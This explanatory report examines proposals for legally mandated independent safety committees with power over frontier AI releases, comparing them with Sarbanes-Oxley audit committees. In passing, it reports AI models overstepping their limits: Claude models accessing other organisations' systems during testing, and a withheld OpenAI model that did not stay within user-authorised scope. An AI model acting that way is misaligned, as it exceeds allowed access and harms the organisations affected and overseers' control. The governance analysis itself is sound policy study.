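# Legally required independent safety committees with authority over frontier AI model releases

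## What a safety committee is and why one might control model releases

A safety committee is a standing body, inside a company or attached to it, that reviews the company's safety decisions. Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest level of general capability, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. The companies that train them, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If the law required independent safety committees, every frontier developer would need one whose members have no ties to management and can delay or stop a model's release.

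### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model starts as a training run, a long computation on a large cluster of chips. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and eventually lets people use it. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, before any customer has access. During external deployment, it becomes available to other people and organisations. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

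OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, describes how test results lead to a decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising it, so the details may change. Under the 2025 version, automated tests look for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

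Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or narrower conditions of release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

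The law already affects release decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European AI law. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if its remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable and records its reasons.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering who there has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's safety policy requires approval from the board and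 a separate trust if the company goes ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk.

Other developers publish less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for go/no-go decisions, the best result in that part of the study. But only three had any meaningful board-level committee oversight of risk, and one of those, Anthropic, scored 25% because it had no designated risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion, and it was often unclear who held a veto. The study scored only documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

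### What boards and their committees do

The board of directors sits above the chief executive. It sets a company's strategic priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). But many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. Although a board can in principle stop any release, it may not hear about a problem in time, or understand it.

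Ordinary company law doesn't demand much of directors either. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* sets out the rule in Delaware, whose company law governs many large firms. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting. Courts hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, which is hard for plaintiffs to prove. A board that had a reporting system, read the reports and approved a dangerous release anyway would have a good chance of avoiding liability.

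OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty gives directors grounds to put safety ahead of revenue, but it does not specify which decisions must be brought to them.

A board committee is a group of directors who exercise specific powers delegated by the board. A familiar example is the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts. A safety committee could take this form, or it could sit outside the board and include people who are not directors. An outside committee would have to get its authority from something other than the board, such as a contract or a law.

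### Where a duty to have a committee can come from

A statute binds every company it covers, and a company cannot repeal it. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Because a statute also binds competitors, a developer does not fall behind them by complying, at least where the law applies.

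Stock exchanges set listing rules, which apply only to companies whose shares trade there. Together with securities regulation, these rules require the audit committees of American public companies to have written charters and independent directors. A developer can avoid listing rules by staying private.

A licence condition is a requirement that a regulator attaches to permission for an activity, such as running a nuclear plant. A company that breaks it can lose that permission. AI models could be regulated this way only if they required a licence, and so some form of government approval.

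A court settlement ends a legal case on agreed terms and binds only the parties to it. OpenAI has a similar agreement, a memorandum of understanding that it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it was restructuring its business. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt releases. It does not apply to other developers.

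Companies also make voluntary pledges, which they can later rewrite. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, as a "voluntary framework". Stelling and colleagues record that the policy's third version dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. They also found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025, without clear justification. Six companies made a further pledge in September 2026, when they signed a document with President Trump agreeing to set up independent committees within or alongside their boards. Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) noted that the document's measures could eventually enter legislation.

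### Four kinds of committee

Safety committees differ in how much power they have when they object. The weakest kind only advises, and management can ignore the advice. OpenAI's leadership can do this with its Safety Advisory Group, which is also not independent. Advisers have some informal leverage. Schuett and colleagues point out that they can publish their objections or resign, and that employees may take their side. This works best on a company that worries about its reputation or has trouble hiring.

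A committee has more force if the company must answer its advice. Management can still refuse, but it has to give reasons, preferably in public. Most executives would rather not sign a written refusal, and a regulator or court can use one later. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on the company's platforms, can require such answers and also makes some binding decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that AI companies need an overseer that can bind them on some matters and require a public response to its recommendations on others. Both are members of the board, so they are recommending their own institution's approach.

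The power to delay goes further, letting the committee hold a release for a fixed period or until the company meets a condition, such as finishing a test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a graduated version of this power for a single project to build artificial general intelligence. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need sign-off from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present the project's board with a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk.

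A committee with a veto can stop a release, and management cannot override it. The same proposal would also give its board this power, through an act of Congress granting it legal authority to permit or disallow the project's actions. Even a veto may not be final. Schuett and colleagues imagine a contract under which the company's board of directors could overrule its ethics board by a vote with the same majority. A law would need to specify whether directors can do this, even if management cannot.

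### Why want one?

The first reason is that a developer collects the revenue and publicity from an early release, but if the model helps someone carry out an attack, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model two months early earns the developer $500 million and adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, four times the gain. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $200 million, and it can expect a $300 million profit from releasing early. Executives who are neither malicious nor careless could therefore choose early release if they consider only the company's own gains and losses.

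Competition can push companies to accept more risk. Schuett and colleagues note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if the adjustment adds no meaningful overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

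People with no stake in the launch date could weigh the risks and benefits differently, but they could also be too cautious. The example leaves out what users gain from having a better model two months sooner, a benefit that also falls largely outside the company. A committee member who expects to be blamed for a disaster but not credited for a useful product has a reason to keep blocking releases.

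The second reason is that so few people decide whether a model is released. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), written after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a small number of executives. Hatheway argued that a safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge is not a safety regime at all. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks companies should manage such risks themselves because they know the models best. Executives do sometimes hold back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorised. But one good decision tells an outsider little about what an executive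 will do next time, when a rival may be closer or money tighter.

One reason to prefer a committee to detailed rules is that legislation is slow. Yoshino and Lemos argue that by the time lawmakers have responded to one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. A law could instead name the people who must agree to a release and let them judge each model on the evidence, so it would not need rewriting for every new capability.

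### The plainest objection

A company's own safety committee may never restrain the company. Schuett and colleagues describe this problem in internal ethics boards staffed by employees. Senior management or the directors can disband such a board, nobody can enforce its decisions, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome. An external board with a binding contract would be stronger, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to one because it would reduce the company's power. Even if a company did agree, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board would be liability for breach of contract.

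A statute would stop the company from refusing to have the committee or abolishing it after a disagreement, but it could not make the members use their powers. Stokel-Walker also distinguishes a legal right to intervene from actually intervening. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told him that outsiders find it hard to know how well a company is governed because it has to disclose so little. Many directors of the OpenAI foundation that controls the business also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill said "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

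A weak committee could even do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may check less thoroughly themselves if they assume the committee will catch their mistakes. A law that required a committee but let management choose its members and decide what they get to read would create this risk. The company could point to an official body, but management would still control the release decision.

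## What laws, accords and proposals ask of AI developers' boards

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge with President Trump on 29 September 2026 called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Several states have passed binding laws on frontier AI, but these mostly cover what developers must publish, report and have audited.

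### The White House Accord

The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The signatories agreed to four layers of controls. The fourth is the committee, which depends on the other three for its information.

The first layer is monitoring. Each company agreed to track its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, which mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promised that their models would not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Before that promise, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems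 during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents too, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The monitoring clause sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The companies agreed to "empower" this team, but the clause lists no powers for it.

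For the third layer, each company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The auditor also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak safeguards could pass if those safeguards worked as designed.

Finally, each company agreed to designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee oversees the teams running the controls, receives reports from them and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. Its members would be directors, so they would have more standing than outside advisers. But the clause does not define "independent" or mention releases.

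The duty to get problems fixed could imply a power over releases, since a committee can hardly ensure that management repairs a safeguard if management may release the model without it. But a company could also argue that it kept its promise by releasing the model now and repairing the safeguard later. Suppose an evaluator reports a week before launch that a model's monitoring misses a third of attempts to use the model for hacking, and that engineers need six weeks to fix this. The accord doesn't settle whether the committee can delay the launch until the fix is ready. Each board would have to decide that when it wrote the committee's charter.

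The clause also does not require management to bring planned releases to the committee. If nobody had reported a problem with a model, the members might not learn about its launch until it was public.

A company that broke these promises would face no penalty under the accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the document is not legally binding, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no certification process. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom.

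According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the accord's commitments do not appear to go much further than what frontier developers had already promised. The newsletter cites external evaluation as an example, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". But the accord's commitments on board committees go beyond what some signatories had written in their earlier safety policies.

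The companies also agreed in the accord to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The newsletter suggests that this commitment could matter more, and it might ease their worries about antitrust law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for companies to "pace the frontier" together but thought they would need a narrow waiver from the government. Plaintiffs have since accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Safety committees would therefore have to be careful about coordinating with each other. A committee that holds back its own company's model is making an ordinary business decision, but an agreement among six committees on when to hold back models would look much more like the arrangement alleged in the lawsuit.

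### What the signatories have done since

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines. The White House listed SpaceX among the participants, where the accord had listed xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

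The commitment on committees was weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance with the accord, which is different from deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release. That deadline allows four months between the signing and the committee's first meeting. Robinson said the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", so a company could release one or more new models before its committee first met.

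These dates apply to all six companies, but the companies differed in what they had put in writing before the accord. The 2025 comparison of twelve developers by Stelling and colleagues, which includes all six, shows these differences.

### How the signatories' earlier policies scored

The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy from 0 to 100% on every criterion. A policy that never mentioned a practice scored 0%, one that partly addressed it scored 25%, and one that covered it comprehensively scored 90% or more. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be.

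The criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues (2025) and describe an ideal, so low scores were likely. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and Anthropic scored highest at 49%. The table shows the six signatories' governance scores and their scores on two practices that the accord now calls for in some form.

| Signatory | Risk governance overall | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
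|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 10% or below |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or below |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or below |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% or below |

OpenAI scored 90% for its committee because its policy lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company that did not sign the accord, also scored 90%. Its policy gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. On paper, that is much more power than the accord's fourth layer provides.

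Four of the six signatories had therefore documented little or nothing about a board committee for AI risk. If they set up such committees by the end of January, the accord will have had some effect, even if the committees turn out to be weak.

A committee also needs people to report to it, and the companies' policies provided little for this. OpenAI's policy described a strong committee but no internal audit of AI risk. Anthropic scored 75% for external review because it had committed to a third-party review roughly once a year, but the reviewers had to check only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Unless the new committees receive the evaluators' original reports, they may read versions that management has edited.

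Despite its name, the "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is a management risk committee, and it scored 90% as one. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four are company officers, so it could not serve as an independent committee. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's policy, which is a reason to treat the company's high scores with some caution.

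The scores measure whether a policy describes a process, so a policy can score well even if the process it describes is bad. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the researchers assessed the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since replaced. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than published policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall, the same as Stelling and colleagues did, but gave Meta 5% compared with their 21%.

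The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, compared with the median of 20%, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest this is because companies can copy governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, while some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a legislator could require a risk committee without waiting for a scientific advance. However, the companies with the best policies may not be the best evidence of what is practical. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading frontier developers, and the researchers note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

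### State laws and the European code

California came close to enacting a much stricter law in 2024, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to assess their models and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits and oversight by a new state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop.

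Its successor, SB 53, became California's frontier AI law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses an earlier draft, from July 2025. The committee called the bill a "light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The draft required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but set no standards for their plans. It defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a release would pose such a risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for going ahead and how it had made the decision.

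That last requirement is a transparency rule, which is far from a duty to have a committee. A developer would comply by publishing an account of how it made the decision, whether an independent committee had spent a month on the evidence or the chief executive had decided alone over a weekend. The second account might embarrass the developer, which has some value, but the model would still have been released.

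The draft also protected employees who reported catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An outside director on a safety committee does not clearly fit any of these descriptions. A law requiring such committees should probably also protect employees who report to their members, since a committee that hears only from management will miss a lot.

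New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws as well. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the recent state laws require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. None of these requirements gives a developer's internal committee a veto over releases. California has since passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The states have so far done more to build outside auditing, the accord's third layer, than board oversight.

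The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Signing is voluntary, but the code has more force than the accord because it is backed by law. The AI Office can also compare a company's framework with set criteria, whereas the California draft let developers choose their own.

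### Proposals for a legal duty

The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Crowell & Moring stress "over time" because the accord does not support codifying them immediately.

If Congress copied the fourth layer into a statute word for word, developers would need a committee, but its members would gain no explicit power over releases. Congress would also have to decide which companies to cover. The accord refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy models than train them. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model doesn't control that model's release, so a committee of its directors would have little to decide. A law limited to frontier developers would avoid this problem.

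Other proposals would do less or apply to fewer companies. In 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the Securities and Exchange Commission, recommended requiring companies that issue securities to disclose how their boards oversee AI deployment. Investors would learn whether a company had a safety committee, but no company would have to create one. The framework by Campos and colleagues offers a model of good risk governance but has no legal force of its own. The proposal for a centralised AGI project would go furthest, with a veto granted by Congress, but would cover only that project. The ethics board that Schuett and colleagues imagine would need the company's consent.

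The most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on outsiders instead. It covers catastrophic risk and is one of the bills that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, split from a large draft on AI they released in June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

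Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. Each "very large" frontier developer would have to retain one for ongoing assessment, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, according to PolicyRisk.

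The bill could produce safety committees indirectly. Its text, also published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), includes "governance policies and practices" in what the verifier assesses. A verifier might find a company's governance inadequate if one executive decides on every release, and the company might then create a committee to satisfy the verifier. But another verifier might accept the same arrangement, and companies would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. Congress could prevent this by writing the committee and its powers into the bill.

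States might find it harder to act on their own if the federal package passes. PolicyRisk describes a ban on new state duties for developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A duty to have a board committee falls outside all three. However, Saxena reports that another part of the original draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, including what a developer does before deployment. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. A committee with power over releases does its most important work before deployment, so a developer that did not want one would have a serious argument in court that the federal law overrides the state's requirement. The state could reply that it was only regulating how companies govern themselves, which American states have long done.

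## The audit committee as a model for a legal mandate

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have independent audit committees. Until then, Congress had mostly left rules about how company boards organise themselves to the states. Legislators drafting a requirement for AI safety committees could borrow much of the rule's wording and learn from the many studies of whether audit committees work.

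### How the committees became compulsory

Many companies had audit committees long before the Act. Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, explains that from the 1970s the exchanges required or encouraged large companies to have them, with a majority or all of the members independent of management. The exchanges defined independence vaguely or not at all. In December 1999 the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ tightened their rules, requiring at least three members with no relationship that might interfere with their independence. A board could still appoint one member with such ties if it decided this was in the company's best interests.

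Then Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telecoms company, went bankrupt after revelations of fraudulent accounting. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) recounts that the House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July. In a Gallup poll that June, 20% of Americans expressed confidence in big business, the lowest share in more than a decade, and elections were due in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July.

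Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Congress legislated badly. Reformers had promoted independent audit committees for years, and she argues that they used Enron's collapse to push ideas that had little to do with its causes. Legislators ignored or didn't know about existing research that cast doubt on these ideas. She recommends a periodic review of any law passed in a crisis. Congress might well take up AI safety committees after a serious accident also, and it would then probably adopt whatever proposal was already available.

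The Act took about two years to put into practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the detailed requirements, Rule 10A-3, in April 2003. The exchanges had until December to write their own rules, and most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after mid-January 2004 or by the end of that October, whichever came first. With a similar delay, an AI developer might release several generations of models before it had to have a committee.

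### What the law requires

Section 301 of *Public Law 107–204* (U.S. Congress, 2002) sets out the audit committee's duties. The current Rule 10A-3, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, repeats them and adds detail.

Every member of the committee must be an independent director, in a fairly narrow sense of "independent". Members may not accept consulting, advisory or other fees from the company, apart from their pay for serving on the board. This includes fees to a member's spouse or young children, or to a law firm or investment bank in which the member is a partner. Members also may not be "affiliated persons", which broadly means people who control the company or work for a business that does. Someone who owns no more than 10% of the voting shares and is not an executive officer is not treated as controlling the company.

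The committee hires the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. An auditor who depended on the finance chief to renew its contract would have an incentive to overlook problems. Romano notes that section 201 of the Act also stops audit firms from selling certain other services, such as designing financial information systems, to the companies they audit, because those fees could create the same incentive.

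Committees must also set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. They can hire lawyers and other advisers when they consider it necessary. The company must pay for the auditor and these advisers, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. Otherwise, management could keep the committee from using its powers by refusing to fund it. The SEC's rule also requires the company to cover the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, which the statute left out.

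The rule on expertise is less strict, because a company can comply without having a financial expert on its audit committee. Section 407 requires it only to disclose whether the committee includes one and, if not, to explain why.

Congress left enforcement to the stock exchanges. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* implements this by requiring an exchange to refuse to list the shares of a company that breaks the rules. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, and it must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a serious breach. A newly listed company needs only one independent committee member when it lists, a majority after 90 days, and a fully independent committee after a year. If a safety committee law copied this timetable, a developer could release a model during the first 90 days with only one independent member on its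 committee.

### A draft for AI developers

Most of these provisions translate easily. A legislator might adapt them as follows.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Independence | Every member of the safety committee must be a director. No member may accept any fee from the developer except for serving on its board, or be affiliated with it. |
| Outside checks | The committee appoints, pays and oversees the external evaluators who test the developer's frontier models. They report directly to the committee, which settles their disagreements with management. |
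| Complaints | The committee must set up procedures for handling concerns about model safety, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. |
| Advisers | The committee may hire its own lawyers and technical advisers whenever it considers this necessary. |
| Funding | The developer must provide the money and computing time that the committee decides it needs for evaluators, advisers and its own expenses. |
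| Expertise | The developer must disclose whether any member is an expert in AI safety and, if none is, explain why. |
| Enforcement | A developer whose committee does not meet these requirements may not release a new frontier model until it fixes the problem. |

The clause on outside checks would probably change the most, because evaluators would send their findings to the committee before management could edit them. A version of section 201 could also stop an evaluator from selling the developer other services, such as help with training the models it tests. The complaints clause would give employees an official route to the independent directors, which California's draft law did not clearly provide.

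The draft gives the committee no power over releases because section 301 contains no similar power. Neither section 301 nor Rule 10A-3 lets an audit committee stop the company from publishing its accounts. The committee's influence comes largely from its control of the auditor. Securities law requires an independent auditor to certify a listed company's accounts, so a refusal is a serious problem for management. An AI evaluator who refused to endorse a model would not have this leverage, because American developers generally do not need an evaluator's certificate to release a model. Under a faithful copy of section 301, the committee could therefore choose the evaluators and read their report, but management could still release a model the evaluators had refused to endorse.

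The law would need another clause, perhaps one barring developers from releasing a frontier model until the evaluators have reported to the committee and the committee has agreed in writing. This clause would provoke most of the opposition, and the audit committee offers no precedent for it.

### Where the comparison fails

A private developer cannot be delisted. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees* notes that the Act's related disclosure rules also cover unlisted companies that file reports with the SEC, but many private companies file none. Delisting would also be a strange punishment for a company such as Google, because its shareholders would suffer for a defect in one committee. An exchange might be reluctant to delist a company for that reason.

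Fines would apply to private companies, but they would have to be large to deter violations. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per day, a single violation lasting two months would cost a developer about $60 million. If releasing a model two months early earned the developer $500 million, as in the earlier illustration, it would still gain about $440 million. The draft enforcement clause therefore blocks new releases instead of relying on fines.

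American companies also prepare their accounts under a shared set of standards, generally accepted accounting principles, so an auditor can point to the standard a company has broken. The standards leave room for honest disagreement, but management and the auditor are at least arguing about the same standards. Klein describes research suggesting that part of an audit committee's job is to weigh both sides' views and arrive at a more balanced report.

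AI safety has no settled equivalent of accounting standards. OpenAI's framework defines a "High" capability, but another developer may define it differently. If an evaluator considered a model's safeguards too weak and management disagreed, the committee would often have only the developer's own policy to judge by. Management could then win the argument by rewriting the policy, unless the law also required the committee to approve any changes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also set up a new public board to oversee auditors. An AI law might need a similar body to decide who is competent to evaluate models. Otherwise, committees could hire evaluators whose methods nobody had examined.

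The two committees also differ because an audit committee oversees a report and a safety committee would oversee a product. An audit committee mostly deals with what has already happened, while a safety committee would have to predict what millions of strangers will do with a model. A company that discovers an error in its accounts can publish corrected figures, which still helps even though investors may have lost a great deal of money in the meantime. A developer that lets people download the model itself cannot get the copies back. Publishing the accounts late may embarrass management, but holding back a finished model means losing sales every week, so a safety committee should expect more pressure than an audit committee gets.

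The two committees also protect different people. Accurate accounts mainly benefit investors, so an investor on the audit committee has good reason to be strict. Klein found less earnings manipulation at companies where an outside shareholder with at least 5% of the shares sat on the committee, although fewer than 2% of the companies had one. A large shareholder on an AI developer's safety committee would have the opposite incentive, because an early release brings in revenue. Rule 10A-3 lets a member own up to 10% of the voting shares without further scrutiny, but a safety committee law should probably set a much lower limit.

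### Enron's own committee

Enron's audit committee looked excellent. According to *Towering collapse*, its six members had the necessary financial literacy and seemed to have the necessary independence. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, had been a professor of accounting at Stanford for 30 years. He had also been dean of the university's business school and had served on Enron's board since the mid-1980s, according to his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Statement of Dr. Robert K. Jaedicke* (2002). The committee nevertheless failed to understand the partnerships that Enron used to hide its debts and inflate its earnings.

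For *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 Enron directors for three to eight hours each. The Independent reported that the subcommittee found separate consultancy fees had compromised the independence of some directors, including Lord Wakeham, a former British energy minister. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now bars audit committee members from accepting such fees.

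The subcommittee also found that Enron paid its directors $350,000 a year, more than twice the average at the 200 largest American companies. A director with that much to lose may hesitate to upset the executives, but Rule 10A-3 excludes pay for board service from its independence test and sets no limit on it. An AI developer could pay the members of its safety committee just as generously, or pay them in shares that rise with each successful release, and they would still count as independent. A safety committee law could close this gap by capping members' pay and requiring it in cash.

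Some of what the directors missed was simple. Enron's bonuses for 2000 came to $750 million, against reported net income of $975 million, and the subcommittee concluded that "[a]pparently, no one on the board ever added up the numbers."

Enron is evidence against the view that independent experts will be enough. The clauses on advisers and outside auditors address its failures more directly than the independence test does, because they let members pay someone to investigate what they cannot work out themselves. But members will only ask for help if they already suspect a problem. A safety committee might not suspect one if a long technical report made a dangerous model look ordinary. Direct access to the evaluators would help, especially if the committee met them without management present.

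### Do independent audit committees work?

Enron is one company, and an unusually bad one. Klein looked for signs of manipulation at ordinary large companies, using 687 observations of S&P 500 firms from 1992 and 1993, outside the financial sector. She measured accruals, the difference between a company's reported earnings and the cash it brought in. Some difference is normal, because a sale may count as earnings before the customer pays. For each industry and year, she estimated the normal amount with an equation of this form, scaling every figure by the company's total assets:

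expected accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment)

A company's "abnormal" accruals are the gap between its actual and expected accruals. Klein treated a large gap in either direction as a sign that managers had adjusted the earnings. The method is indirect, since an unusual year would also produce a gap, even if managers reported it honestly.

About 87% of the companies had audit committees with a majority of independent members, and 43% had fully independent ones. After accounting for company size, debt and other factors, Klein found that abnormal accruals were smaller where independent members had a majority, by an estimated third or so in one version of the model. She found no meaningful difference between companies with fully independent committees and the rest, which surprised her because the exchanges had just adopted full independence as their standard.

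The result for majorities is less solid than it first appears, partly because only about 90 of the observations involved committees without an independent majority. When Klein tried cutoffs of 40% and 60% in a simpler version of the analysis, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. She took this as a sign that a majority is the critical threshold, but it could also mean that the finding is fragile. The published version of the study, Klein (2002), added evidence that abnormal accruals rose sharply when companies made their boards or audit committees less independent.

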